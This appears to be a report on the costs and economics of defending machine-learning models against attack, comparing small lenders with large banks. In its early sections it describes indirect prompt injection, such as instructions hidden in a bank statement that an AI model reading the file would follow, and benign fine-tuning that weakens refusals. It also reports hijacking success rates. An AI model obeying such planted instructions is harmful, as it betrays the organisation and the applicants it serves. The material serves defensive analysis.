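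Suppliers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to 2023. The effect depends on the examples used, and harmless ones that the model represents similarly to harmful ones are known to weaken refusals. A lender that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its old correspondence could therefore weaken the model's refusals without seeing any sign of it in everyday answers.

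Some of the protection the supplier paid for survives fine-tuning. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple linear classifier can still pick out harmful requests from the hidden states of a fine-tuned model that has become less likely to refuse them. A firm with an open-weight model might recover some of the lost protection by adding such a classifier, known as a probe. It still has to retest the model after each round of fine-tuning, which a customer who uses a hosted model unchanged does not have to do.

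### The user's own documents and tools

The guards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI describe mainly stop people from using a model to harm others. A lender may worry instead that an applicant could hide an instruction in a bank statement, and that the lender's AI assistant might follow it when it reads the file. NIST calls this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection, and warns of the same risk from emails, websites and shared code.

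*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack 13 leading models with such injections. Attackers succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Separate guards don't necessarily help. For instance, Oblakov and colleagues' guard checks only the text it receives, so it cannot detect an instruction in a document that the firm never passes to it.

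Suppliers do defend their own products against hijacking. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, from 31.5% to 0.5%. For its successor, Opus 5, Anthropic reports a rate of 3.7% without the safeguards. With them, and in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A firm that uses Anthropic's browser agent gets both the model and the safeguards, but one that builds its own agent on the same model may get only the model. It then has to limit what the agent can do and check the documents the agent reads.

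### Cheaper service tiers

Suppliers sell models at several prices, and a small organisation is more likely to buy a cheap one. The next table shows how often hidden instructions worked against models from mid-2026. The first column of results is from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where an attack counts as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. The second is from the suppliers' own tests. OpenAI's results appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and Anthropic's are for browser agents without the extra safeguards.

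| Model | Within 15 attempts | Supplier's own test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (most expensive) | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 43.9% | 2.94% |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Anthropic Sonnet 5 (cheaper than Opus) | 5.9% | 0.93% |

The two tests rank OpenAI's three tiers in opposite orders. With 15 attempts, the cheapest model was more than twice as vulnerable as the most expensive, but in OpenAI's own test it did slightly better. Sonnet 5 also did worse than Opus 5 in one test and better in the other. The test with repeated attempts is probably closer to what a determined attacker would do, since an attack that works 3% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. Customers of cheap tiers may well get less protection, but the difference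 between suppliers is larger. In the test with 15 attempts, Sonnet 5 was more robust than OpenAI's most expensive model.

Cheap models are also improving. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, and it is much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It also costs around 75% less to run, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

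### Relying on a few suppliers

A large supplier can afford tests that no small customer could. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest guard system. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $174,000, or less than $2 each if 100,000 customers shared it. Customers also benefit when the supplier fixes a weakness found elsewhere.

Organisations that rely on a supplier's defences must accept its decisions about what to block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attacks while it works on reducing false alarms. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold with two levels of safeguards, the looser one only for vetted people and organisations. The stricter version blocks some harmless work in biology and cybersecurity.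 A small security consultancy without vetted access would have to accept those refusals or use another model.

Protection can also change when the supplier releases a new version. Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every hijacking test that Anthropic reported. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of agents. Customers can't easily compare suppliers either, because suppliers publish different tests. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection, while Anthropic published success rates with and without safeguards.

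Customers of one supplier also share its weaknesses, and changing supplier may not remove them, since Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that work across several families of models. One new attack could therefore reach thousands of small firms at once. A hosted model is still probably safer for any one of those firms than a model it has fine-tuned and never tested. A common failure is a greater danger to the economy as a whole than to any one firm, and no single customer has much reason to pay to reduce that danger.

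## When robustness is worth its cost to an organisation

A robust model costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is not worth the expense for an organisation that nobody attacks. Raff and colleagues think most companies are close to that position, and advise them to make their models as accurate as possible and deal with attacks in other ways. They support this partly with a short calculation, which also helps to show when an organisation's size matters.

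### The break-even calculation

The calculation compares the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. It uses five quantities:

- *A* is the ordinary model's clean accuracy.
- *p* is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- *z* is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- *c*ₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- *c*ₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

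Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The paper's list of assumptions has every attack on the robust model failing, but its first equation lets attacks succeed at that model's ordinary error rate, 1 − *A* + *z*. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the ordinary model's expected cost per prediction and the right side is the robust model's. Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust model is better when

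$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n(1-p)\,z$$

A robust defence is worthwhile only if the attacks it stops would do more harm than the extra ordinary mistakes it makes. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the condition becomes *Ap* > *z*, where *A* is the original model's accuracy, *p* is the share of predictions that are attacked, and *z* is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its predictions. A robust replacement would need at least 94.05% accuracy to be worthwhile. With the loss of about eight points typical on CIFAR-10, attacks would have to exceed 8.4% of predictions.

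The paper then adds the extra cost of robust training, *D*. The printed equation subtracts the cost of successful attacks on the robust model where it should add it, which looks like a sign error, because only a plus sign leads to the result the authors state, *c*ₙ = *D*/(*Ap* − *z*). They also don't say how many predictions *D* has to cover, although every other term is a cost per prediction. An extension that is not in their paper divides *D* by *N*, the number of predictions the model makes before its owner replaces it:

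$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n(1-p)\,z + \frac{D}{N}$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of predictions are attacks, and robust training lowers accuracy by half a point and costs $50,000. Suppose also that an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $20. The robust model then saves 18.9 cents per prediction by stopping attacks and loses half a cent through extra mistakes, so it pays for itself after about 272,000 predictions. After paying for the training, a bank that scores five million applications would gain about $870,000. A lender that scores 5,000 would save only about $920, leaving it about $49,000 worse off.

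The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Saved on attacks, per prediction | Lost on ordinary errors, per prediction | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 cents | 0.5 cents | 272,000 |
| Accuracy loss of 8 points | 17.4 cents | 7.9 cents | 527,000 |
| Accuracy loss of 8 points, both errors cost $1 | 0.9 cents | 7.9 cents | Never pays |
| Attacks are 0.1% of predictions | 1.9 cents | 0.5 cents | 3.6 million |
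| Errors cost $500 and $10,000 | $94.50 | $2.48 | 543 |

The last row matters most for a lender, because a bad loan can lose far more than $20. The average loan in the data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used was about $14,100. If a successful attack costs $10,000, a lender with 5,000 applications easily clears the threshold. Whether robustness is worth its cost depends on the total money at stake across all predictions, so a small firm that makes a few expensive decisions can have more at stake than a busy website that makes millions of trivial ones.

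### What a small firm loses by going without

Fixed costs weigh more on small organisations in this calculation, as the argument about the gap assumes, but it is less clear whether small organisations are much worse off without the defence. The small lender in the first example does better by leaving its model unprotected than by paying $50,000 to save $920. An organisation that calculates correctly turns down robust training only when the training would save it less than *D*, so it loses less than *D* by going without. The loss could still be serious for a firm that would gain from the training but cannot raise the money.

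Most of the $50,000 would have to be staff time, because the extra computing for a small loan model costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. The small lender would also gain if someone else had already done the difficult work and the whole job cost less than $920.

### How many attacks a robust model stops

The formula favours robust models. In the second row of the table, the robust model is 87% accurate and also stops 87% of attacks. The average robust CIFAR-10 model has 87% clean accuracy but only 53% robust accuracy. Using 53% in the formula raises the threshold from 527,000 to about 1.9 million predictions.

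The formula also assumes that ordinary models fail under every attack, which overstates the benefit of robust training. The ordinary loan transformer still caught about half of the defaulters under the most damaging attack. If robust training stops only an extra 22% of attacks, as it did for that model, the threshold in the first example rises to about 1.3 million predictions. Those attacks were also white-box. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, which leaves fewer successful attacks for a robust model to prevent.

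Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, avoid both simplifications by using measured accuracy under attack. For a well-known pair of CIFAR-10 models, they find that the undefended one makes fewer mistakes overall unless attacks exceed about 17% of inputs. They assume that all mistakes cost the same, and they think an attacker may control as little as 1% of inputs in practice. At that level, a defender might sensibly keep the undefended model even if the attacker never stops.

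### How attackers choose

The calculation assumes that attacks make up the same share of predictions at every organisation, and most of the large user's advantage comes from that assumption. Suppose instead that a gang sends 500 attacks each to the small lender and the bank. With the costs in the first example and free training, a robust model would save the lender about $9,400 but cost the bank about $15,500, because the bank would make extra mistakes on nearly five million honest applications to stop the same 500 attacks.

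Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since large organisations usually have more to steal. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that an attacker picks the target with the highest expected value, the prize multiplied by the chance of success. A fairly well-defended bank can then be a better target than a careless small firm. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) finds a similar effect in a model with two groups of organisations. When one group has more to lose and so will pay higher ransoms, attackers concentrate on it and the other group becomes safer.

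Defence can also change the attack rate. Samsinger and colleagues work out when an attack is worth making. If success brings the attacker *G*, failure costs *F* and preparing the attack costs *O*, it pays when

$$\text{success rate} > \frac{O+F}{G+F}$$

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000, a failed one costs $9 and preparation costs $1. Attacking then pays at any success rate above about 1%, so even a model that stops 94.5% of attacks doesn't deter the fraudster. If failure costs $100, perhaps because the fraudster can't reuse a stolen identity, the threshold rises to about 9% and the same model is a deterrent. A model that stops only 53% of attacks isn't a deterrent in either case. The team expects failure to cost attackers very little, because most such crimes go unpunished. Even where deterrence is possible, it can cost the defender more than the loss it prevents, according to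 the model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026).

### Estimating the costs and the attack rate

The cost of an attack is hard to estimate from ordinary losses. Raff and colleagues point out that an ordinary borrower who should not have been given a loan may still repay it, or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. They think the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, which could be enough to reverse their advice.

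The attacker's budget is also uncertain, but a defender can work with a cautious guess. According to *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), the defender needs to know only the least that an attack could cost. A model that withstands attackers at that cost also withstands attackers who have to pay more.

Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions to estimate the attack rate. If 300 checks turn up no attacks, an organisation can be about 95% sure that attacks make up less than 1% of its predictions, provided its checkers can recognise an attack. The small lender and the bank both need about 300 checks, so finding out whether the defence is worthwhile is itself a fixed cost. At $10 each, the checks cost the lender 60 cents per application and the bank less than a tenth of a cent.

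### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues prefer measures that make attacks rarer. An organisation can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the model, which limits how freely an attacker can experiment. It can add hand-written rules, send suspicious cases to a person, or retrain often so that an attack built for the old model stops working. To protect training data, it can attach a digital signature to each example and its label. If either is later changed, the signature fails and the organisation can restore a clean copy. Signatures help against poisoning, but not against a borrower who lies on an application.

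Raff and colleagues describe a fraud that took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to validate invoices. The criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints instead or, better, registering people in person and then giving them a cryptographic key for signing. Adversarial training would probably have done little to stop the fraud, because it protects against slight alterations to an image and the deepfakes were convincing pictures of real faces.

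Such measures cost money and can annoy customers. An online lender that made every borrower register in person would lose much of its appeal. Signing keys and hand-written rules also need someone competent to maintain them, which is another fixed cost. The cost of human checks grows with the number of cases.

Suppose the small lender whose errors cost $500 and $10,000 can check payslips for $2 per application, and that this stops 95% of attacks. The lender would spend $10,000 and avoid about $475,000 in losses. The remaining attacks would make up 0.05% of applications. At that rate, robust training is worth its cost only above about 22,500 applications, so this lender would no longer need it. The bank would spend $10 million on the same checks and still gain from robust training. A firm that makes few but valuable decisions may do better to invest in a person who checks documents than in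 a robust model.

A firm can also limit what its model does, for example by having it approve only small loans and sending large ones to staff. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. When breaches are very costly and controls are weak, a more capable system can lead the company to use AI less, because the system needs broader access and can do more damage if someone takes control of it.

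Defences outside the model don't always work. Attackers could study the antivirus product Cylance on their own computers, find the text that its model associated with safe files, and add that text to malware. Raff and colleagues describe robust training as one of the few workable answers in that case, since the company could not restrict access to a product it sold to the public. They also recommend considering it for governments, for firms whose models go into other companies' products, and for targets that offer a high reward, including banks and other financial institutions. A small lender may therefore have reason to consider it despite its size. They expect more organisations to need robust training over time, because once a company has fixed its easier weaknesses, attacking the model becomes the easiest way in.

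### Harm to customers and partners

The break-even formula includes only the organisation's own costs. On a peer-to-peer platform, much of the loss from a bad loan falls on the people who funded it, and a fraudster who borrows in someone else's name harms that person too. In the first example, with 5,000 applications, robust training is worthwhile for society if each successful attack causes more than about $1,040 of harm to outsiders, but the lender would still refuse to pay for it. A full calculation would also include the harm to honest applicants whom a less accurate model turns away.

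*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) makes the best-developed version of this objection, though it is about cybersecurity in general rather than adversarial examples. It describes "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. These organisations may reasonably have calculated that attackers would not bother with them. Murphy and Stone argue that AI undermines this calculation by doing work that used to need skilled people, which makes many more targets profitable to attack. In the break-even formula, raising the attack rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers the threshold from 3.6 million predictions to 272,000.

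Murphy and Stone's main example is the credit agency Equifax, which left part of its system without a critical update for months in 2017. Hackers took records on about 148 million Americans. The settlement provided at least $380 million to compensate them, or about $2.57 per person. Murphy and Stone point out that companies often pay nothing for the harm that a breach does to others. Equifax was a large company with a security executive and regular audits, so small organisations are not the only ones that fall behind on updates. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that smaller organisations can't afford big security teams or the most talented people, but can still carry substantial risk.

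The argument about incentives also applies to machine-learning models, but the evidence is harder to apply to them. A firm slow to update its software may not have a model that anyone would want to fool, and stolen customer records can harm far more people than one fraudulent loan.

Economists also disagree about whether firms left to themselves spend too little on security. In the standard account, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes from Kunreuther and Heal, one firm's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk, so everyone spends less than would be best for the group. Bono argues that firms may instead spend too much on avoiding being the next target, because a firm that protects itself can send attackers elsewhere. If the bank makes its model robust, some of its fraudsters may try the small lender, whose losses then rise although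 its own model is no worse.

de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, show how both accounts can be right. When attacks strike at random, firms in their model always spend too little. When attackers choose their targets, firms spend too much if they share little information with one another, and too little if they share a lot. Two lenders that compete for borrowers but exchange no data would fit the first of those cases, and a lender that passes customer records to partners would fit the second.

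Bono thinks firms spend too little on shared detection. A pattern of fraud may be visible only across many lenders' applications, but each lender that contributes data gets only a small part of the benefit. His argument is economic, and he has not derived it from a full model of many defenders. If he is right, small lenders might gain more from pooling their fraud reports than from each training a robust model.

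## What large and small organisations do about attacks on their models

Costly defences can create a gap between large and small organisations only if the large ones pay for them. In interviews and surveys published since 2020, few organisations of any size had a defence specifically for their models. The questions usually covered every kind of attack on models, including poisoning them and copying them through queries, so the answers describe model security in general rather than adversarial training.

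### Who has a defence

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized businesses. Only three organisations said that they secured their machine-learning systems. Twenty-two said that they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Most of the 28 worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, where one would expect more caution than usual.

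The sample had only ten smaller organisations, so at least 15 of the 25 that answered were large. Three of the 25 had defences. Even if all three were large, at least four fifths of the large organisations that answered had none. The assumption that large organisations pay for protection was therefore mostly false in 2020.

The interviews contain one sign of a difference by size. All six organisations that were ready to assign staff to the problem were large companies or government bodies. If government bodies count as large, six of the 18 large organisations were ready to assign staff, compared with none of the ten smaller ones. Chance alone would produce such a split about one time in 20, so this is modest evidence that large organisations give the problem more priority. Being ready to assign staff also doesn't mean that an organisation has a defence.

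*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) covers only start-ups, which Kumar and colleagues left out. It is based on interviews with 15 practitioners at 11 European companies, all with fewer than 200 employees, who drew how one of their projects worked and explained where threats might come from. Fourteen of them also filled in a questionnaire. Nine of the 14 had doctorates and 12 had studied machine learning in lectures or seminars, but only six said that security was on their company's checklist for models, compared with 13 for performance. Many participants confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and might move from adversarial examples to cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

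These interviews cannot show that start-ups know less than large companies, because no large companies took part. The team approached two multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners which of seven types of protective measure their organisations had. Of these practitioners, 22% worked at organisations with fewer than 50 employees and 32% at organisations with more than 500. Company size did not significantly predict the number of measures reported. Organisations had more measures if they had already encountered an attack, expected one, or had more experience of running models. Participants who knew about attacks on models also reported more measures.

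This is evidence against a large gap in general precautions, but weak evidence about robustness. The measures included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so an organisation could score well without making any model more robust. The team planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one. If large companies have usually run models for longer, an analysis that includes both size and experience can also attribute to experience a gap that small firms would still face.

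The participants probably knew more about the subject than most practitioners do. The team recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests robustness, and nine people declined because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work.

### Reported attacks

Twenty-four of the 139 participants, or 17%, told Grosse and colleagues that someone had got round one of their AI systems or workflows. Their descriptions reduce that number considerably:

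| What the participant described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 3 |
| Poisoned training | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security incident, such as stolen computing | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three reports of adversarial inputs concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third was a fairly clear case, in which job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the poisoning cases came from inside the organisation, where workers stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

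The true number is probably higher. In answer to a different question, another participant described users who tested comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then shared the results, which is a simple black-box attack. Many organisations would not notice an attack. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 practitioners, none of whom said that they monitored their models for attacks.

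Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between an organisation's size and whether it had been attacked. But they had only 24 reports of attacks, most of them vague or about something else, so the test could have detected only a very strong link. We can't tell from the survey whether small firms face fewer attacks than large ones, as many, or more. Publicised cases don't answer the question either. Mink and colleagues mention criminals who fooled face recognition at the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate victims, and attackers who poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Both targets are well known, and a fraud at a lender with 20 employees would rarely make the news.

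More recent figures look far worse but count different things. Hale (2026), in *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues*, reports that four in five organisations have had an AI security incident or vulnerability. A vulnerability is only a weakness, and a company's own testers may have found it before any attacker did. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), a telephone survey of 350 businesses for the UK's science and technology ministry, counts vulnerabilities and breaches separately. Among firms that had outsourced the development of their AI, 11% had found a vulnerability without suffering a breach, and 4% had suffered a breach. There were only about 35 such firms, so the 4% is one or two firms.

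### What British businesses do

Of the businesses in DSIT's survey, 239 already used AI and the rest planned to. Among the users, 40% said they had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% did not know. The share with such practices was lower, at 31%, among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees).

The figure was also 31% among businesses that had bought ready-made AI products. Micro businesses were more likely than others to buy ready-made systems for working with images, so part of the difference by size may come from how firms get their AI. A firm that rents a chatbot has less to secure than one that builds its own model. Of the 94 firms in the survey that used machine learning, about 20 had developed it in-house, and only firms like these could consider adversarial training.

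The 40% looks like a big improvement on earlier studies, but much of the increase comes from a looser definition.

| Study | Who answered | What counted | Share with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 25 organisations | Securing machine-learning systems | 12% |
| Mink and colleagues, 2023 | 21 practitioners | Having implemented a defence against attacks on models | 5% |
| DSIT, 2024 | 239 businesses using AI | Any security practice specifically for AI | 40% |

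Of the organisations that had or planned such practices, 27% mentioned firewalls to DSIT's interviewers, 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties, and 29% did not know what the practices were or would be. A firewall does not stop a loan application with a false income, because the application arrives by the normal route. Awareness may well have grown since 2020, but these three studies do not show that models have become more robust.

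Differences by size were much clearer in ordinary security. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, 88% had a formal security policy, compared with 60% of micro businesses, and 93% had a plan to keep running after an attack, compared with 51%. Micro businesses were slightly more likely to pay an outside firm to manage their security, at 52% against 44%. If protection for models develops in the same way, large organisations will write their own procedures and many small ones will depend on a contractor.

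The survey is not representative. It included only 43 large businesses, and interviewers called almost 11,000 businesses to get 350 interviews. DSIT deliberately oversampled medium and large businesses and did not correct for this, so the overall percentages probably make the average British firm look better than it is.

### What practitioners say stops them

Mink and colleagues asked why so few models have defences. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them, and only one had implemented a defence.

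Employers and universities rarely required anyone to learn about attacks on models. Participants took security courses on passwords and phishing, but none covered these attacks. One participant told the interviewers, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields."

Some participants who knew about the attacks misjudged their own exposure. An attacker can build adversarial examples from queries alone, but one participant, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Another offered colleagues a treat if they could break a model by feeding it any input they liked. Such tests find crashes and odd errors, but people typing in strange values are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that PGD finds.

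Often nobody was responsible for the security of models. Developers expected the security team to handle it, but that team worked separately and seldom spoke to them. This problem may well be worse in large organisations. Kumar and colleagues found that in some organisations one person did both jobs, and that person cannot leave security to someone else.

Participants talked about money in three ways. The first quotation in the table comes from a data scientist who worked for a military intelligence agency and had seen many attacks on models.

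| Cost | What participants said |
|---|---|
| Specialists | A company would need "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year |
| Time | Short projects leave no time to develop a defence, or to read the research first |
| Accuracy | One said that a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy; another thought customers would accept it if the threat could ruin the project |

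Mink and colleagues report no complaints about the price of computing, although the millions of dollars a year may include some computing costs. The lack of complaints fits the low cost estimates for small models.

Many participants would have liked a ready-made defence in the software they already used, but none knew of one. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had listed three free toolkits for testing models against attacks. Practitioners who found research papers hard to apply may have needed something more finished, but that cannot be why they did not use the toolkits, because they had never heard of them. By contrast, some security staff in the earlier interviews wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning software from large companies already resisted attacks.

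The paper does not compare participants by employer size, and freelancers on one website may not be typical of the profession. The paper is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it does not show how common each one is or whether small firms face more of them.

### AI as a security tool

In 2025, 26.7% of large firms used AI for cybersecurity, compared with 9.6% of medium-sized firms and 3.7% of small ones, according to figures published on 26 October 2026 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These figures cover the use of AI for security, not the protection of AI models from attack. Gibson (2026), in *As business turns to AI for cybersecurity, individuals expand privacy protection*, gives detecting cyberattacks and checking users' identities as examples of such use.

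A bank can use AI to spot intruders and still leave its loan model open to adversarial examples. Each AI security tool is also another model that someone may try to fool, as security researchers did with the antivirus product Cylance. Nordqvist (2026), in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity*, adds that the figures measure the use of AI tools, not how much protection they gave, and that a business may not need AI to be secure.

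Much of the sevenfold difference between large and small firms arises because large firms are more likely to use AI at all. OECD (2026) reports that 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025, a ratio of three. By these figures, about half of the large firms that use AI use it for security, compared with about a fifth of the small ones, a ratio of 2.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives the sevenfold difference.

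In 2025, 5.3% of all firms used AI for security, a share 23% higher than in 2024 and 69% higher than in 2023. These figures combine firms of every size, so they can't be used to tell whether small firms are catching up. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the international small-business association ICSB, gives two years of figures by firm size, but they cover AI use in general.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
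|---|---|---|
| Large firms using AI | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Medium-sized firms using AI | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Small firms using AI | 7.0% | 17.5% |
| Large minus small | 23.4 points | 34.6 points |
| Large divided by small | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The gap between large and small firms grew by 11 percentage points while the ratio fell, so the same figures can be used to argue that small firms are falling behind or catching up. OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) gives adoption rates of 40% for large firms and 11.9% for small ones, which put both the gap and the ratio between their values for the two years. A study of protection would have the same ambiguity, so it should report both the gap and the ratio.

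The OECD excludes financial services and firms with fewer than ten employees from its count of AI users, so none of this covers the small lender or the bank.

### Price, skill, awareness or priority

Lack of awareness and low priority are the obstacles with the most evidence. Ten of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst worried more about malware and fraudulent emails, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". In DSIT's survey, 14% of the businesses that neither had nor planned AI-specific practices had not considered them or did not know enough about them. Another 14% used AI for nothing sensitive, and 11% used it too little to bother. Cost is not among the main reasons that DSIT reports.

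A firm with little at stake may be right to give attacks on its models low priority. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, practitioners who dismissed adversarial inputs most often said that no attacker could get at the data, that the attack made no sense for their product, or that nobody would have a motive, and some of them were probably right.

The interviews may also understate the importance of price. Someone who has never heard of adversarial training cannot have rejected it as too expensive, and few organisations have got far enough to ask what a defence would cost. The data scientist who complained of needing specialists worth millions of dollars a year had more experience of these attacks than the other participants. If awareness spreads, more organisations may find that they cannot afford the defences they need.

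For small firms, the unaffordable part would mostly be staff. Three or four specialists would make up between 6% and 40% of the workforce of a firm with 10 to 49 employees, whereas the computing for a robust version of a common image classifier costs an estimated $120. Lack of skill and high price are therefore largely the same obstacle for a small firm, and hiring specialists is the kind of fixed cost on which the argument about the gap depends. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports a similar mixture of obstacles to digital tools in general. In its survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses, which was also not representative, businesses cited lack of time, maintenance costs and gaps in skills.

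### A study that would measure the gap

These researchers asked people what their organisations did, but did not attack any models themselves. Many of those people do not know what an adversarial example is, so their answers are a poor substitute for measuring robust accuracy. Measuring the protection gap would require running the same attacks on the models of comparable organisations of different sizes, and repeating them some years later.

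Researchers comparing large and small organisations should choose ones that use their models for the same job. Consumer lenders would suit this, because they range from a few employees to many thousands and all predict who will repay. Researchers could draw them at random from an official register, in groups with 10 to 49, 50 to 249 and 250 or more employees. They should include lenders that rent a model or buy its scores, because the defences that come from the supplier may be the best protection small firms have.

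Every model would face attackers with the same knowledge, the same number of queries and the same limits on what an applicant could plausibly change. Using a fixed set of attacks makes the scores comparable but can make an unusual defence look stronger than it is, so an expert should also spend the same number of hours trying to break each model. The researchers would then repeat the attacks on the lender's whole process, including payslip checks. A small lender with a weak model and careful staff might do better on that test than a bank that approves loans automatically.

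With *R* for the average robust accuracy of a group in year *t*, the gap is

$$G_t = \bar{R}_{\text{large},\,t} - \bar{R}_{\text{small},\,t}$$

and it has widened between two rounds if *G* is larger in the later one. Suppose that robust accuracy varies between lenders of similar size with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers would need about 63 lenders in each group. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap would take about 125 in each group if they drew new lenders for the second round. If they tested the same lenders again, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 38 would be enough.

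A government or a large foundation could afford such a study. Testing two groups of 63 lenders would cost about $500,000 per round if an expert spent 40 hours on each lender at $100 an hour. Getting access would be harder. Companies that refused even an interview are unlikely to let strangers attack their models, and those that agree may be the ones most confident of their defences. A financial regulator could probably persuade more lenders to take part than a university could, especially if it promised to publish only averages.

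The same study could test what stops small lenders from fixing their models. After the first round, the researchers could randomly divide the small lenders into four groups. One would get free computing, another a specialist's time, and a third only a report on how each lender's own model had failed. The fourth would get nothing until the study ended. If the report alone led lenders to fix their models, the obstacle was a lack of awareness. If only the specialist helped, it was a lack of skill. If free computing led to fixes, that would be the first direct evidence for the usual argument about the cost of robust training. Four groups would require more small lenders than the comparison by size, probably a few hundred.

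## Shared models, tools and public computing

Training a robust model is expensive, but once somebody has paid for it, any number of small firms can download the model at almost no cost. Governments and companies can share the cost of defence by sharing the computing needed for training, the software for attacking and testing a model, or the finished model.

### Why firms publish too few robust models

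In the earlier break-even example, robust training cost $50,000 and would have saved the small lender only $920. But 55 such lenders would save $50,600 between them, which is enough to pay for one model that they all use. If making the model costs *C*, and lender *i* saves *b*ᵢ by using it but spends *a*ᵢ on adapting it, the model is worth making when

$$\sum_i (b_i - a_i) > C$$

A lender acting alone will make it only if its own saving exceeds *C*. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily stop others from using it. People tend to supply too little of such goods, because each would rather wait for someone else to pay.

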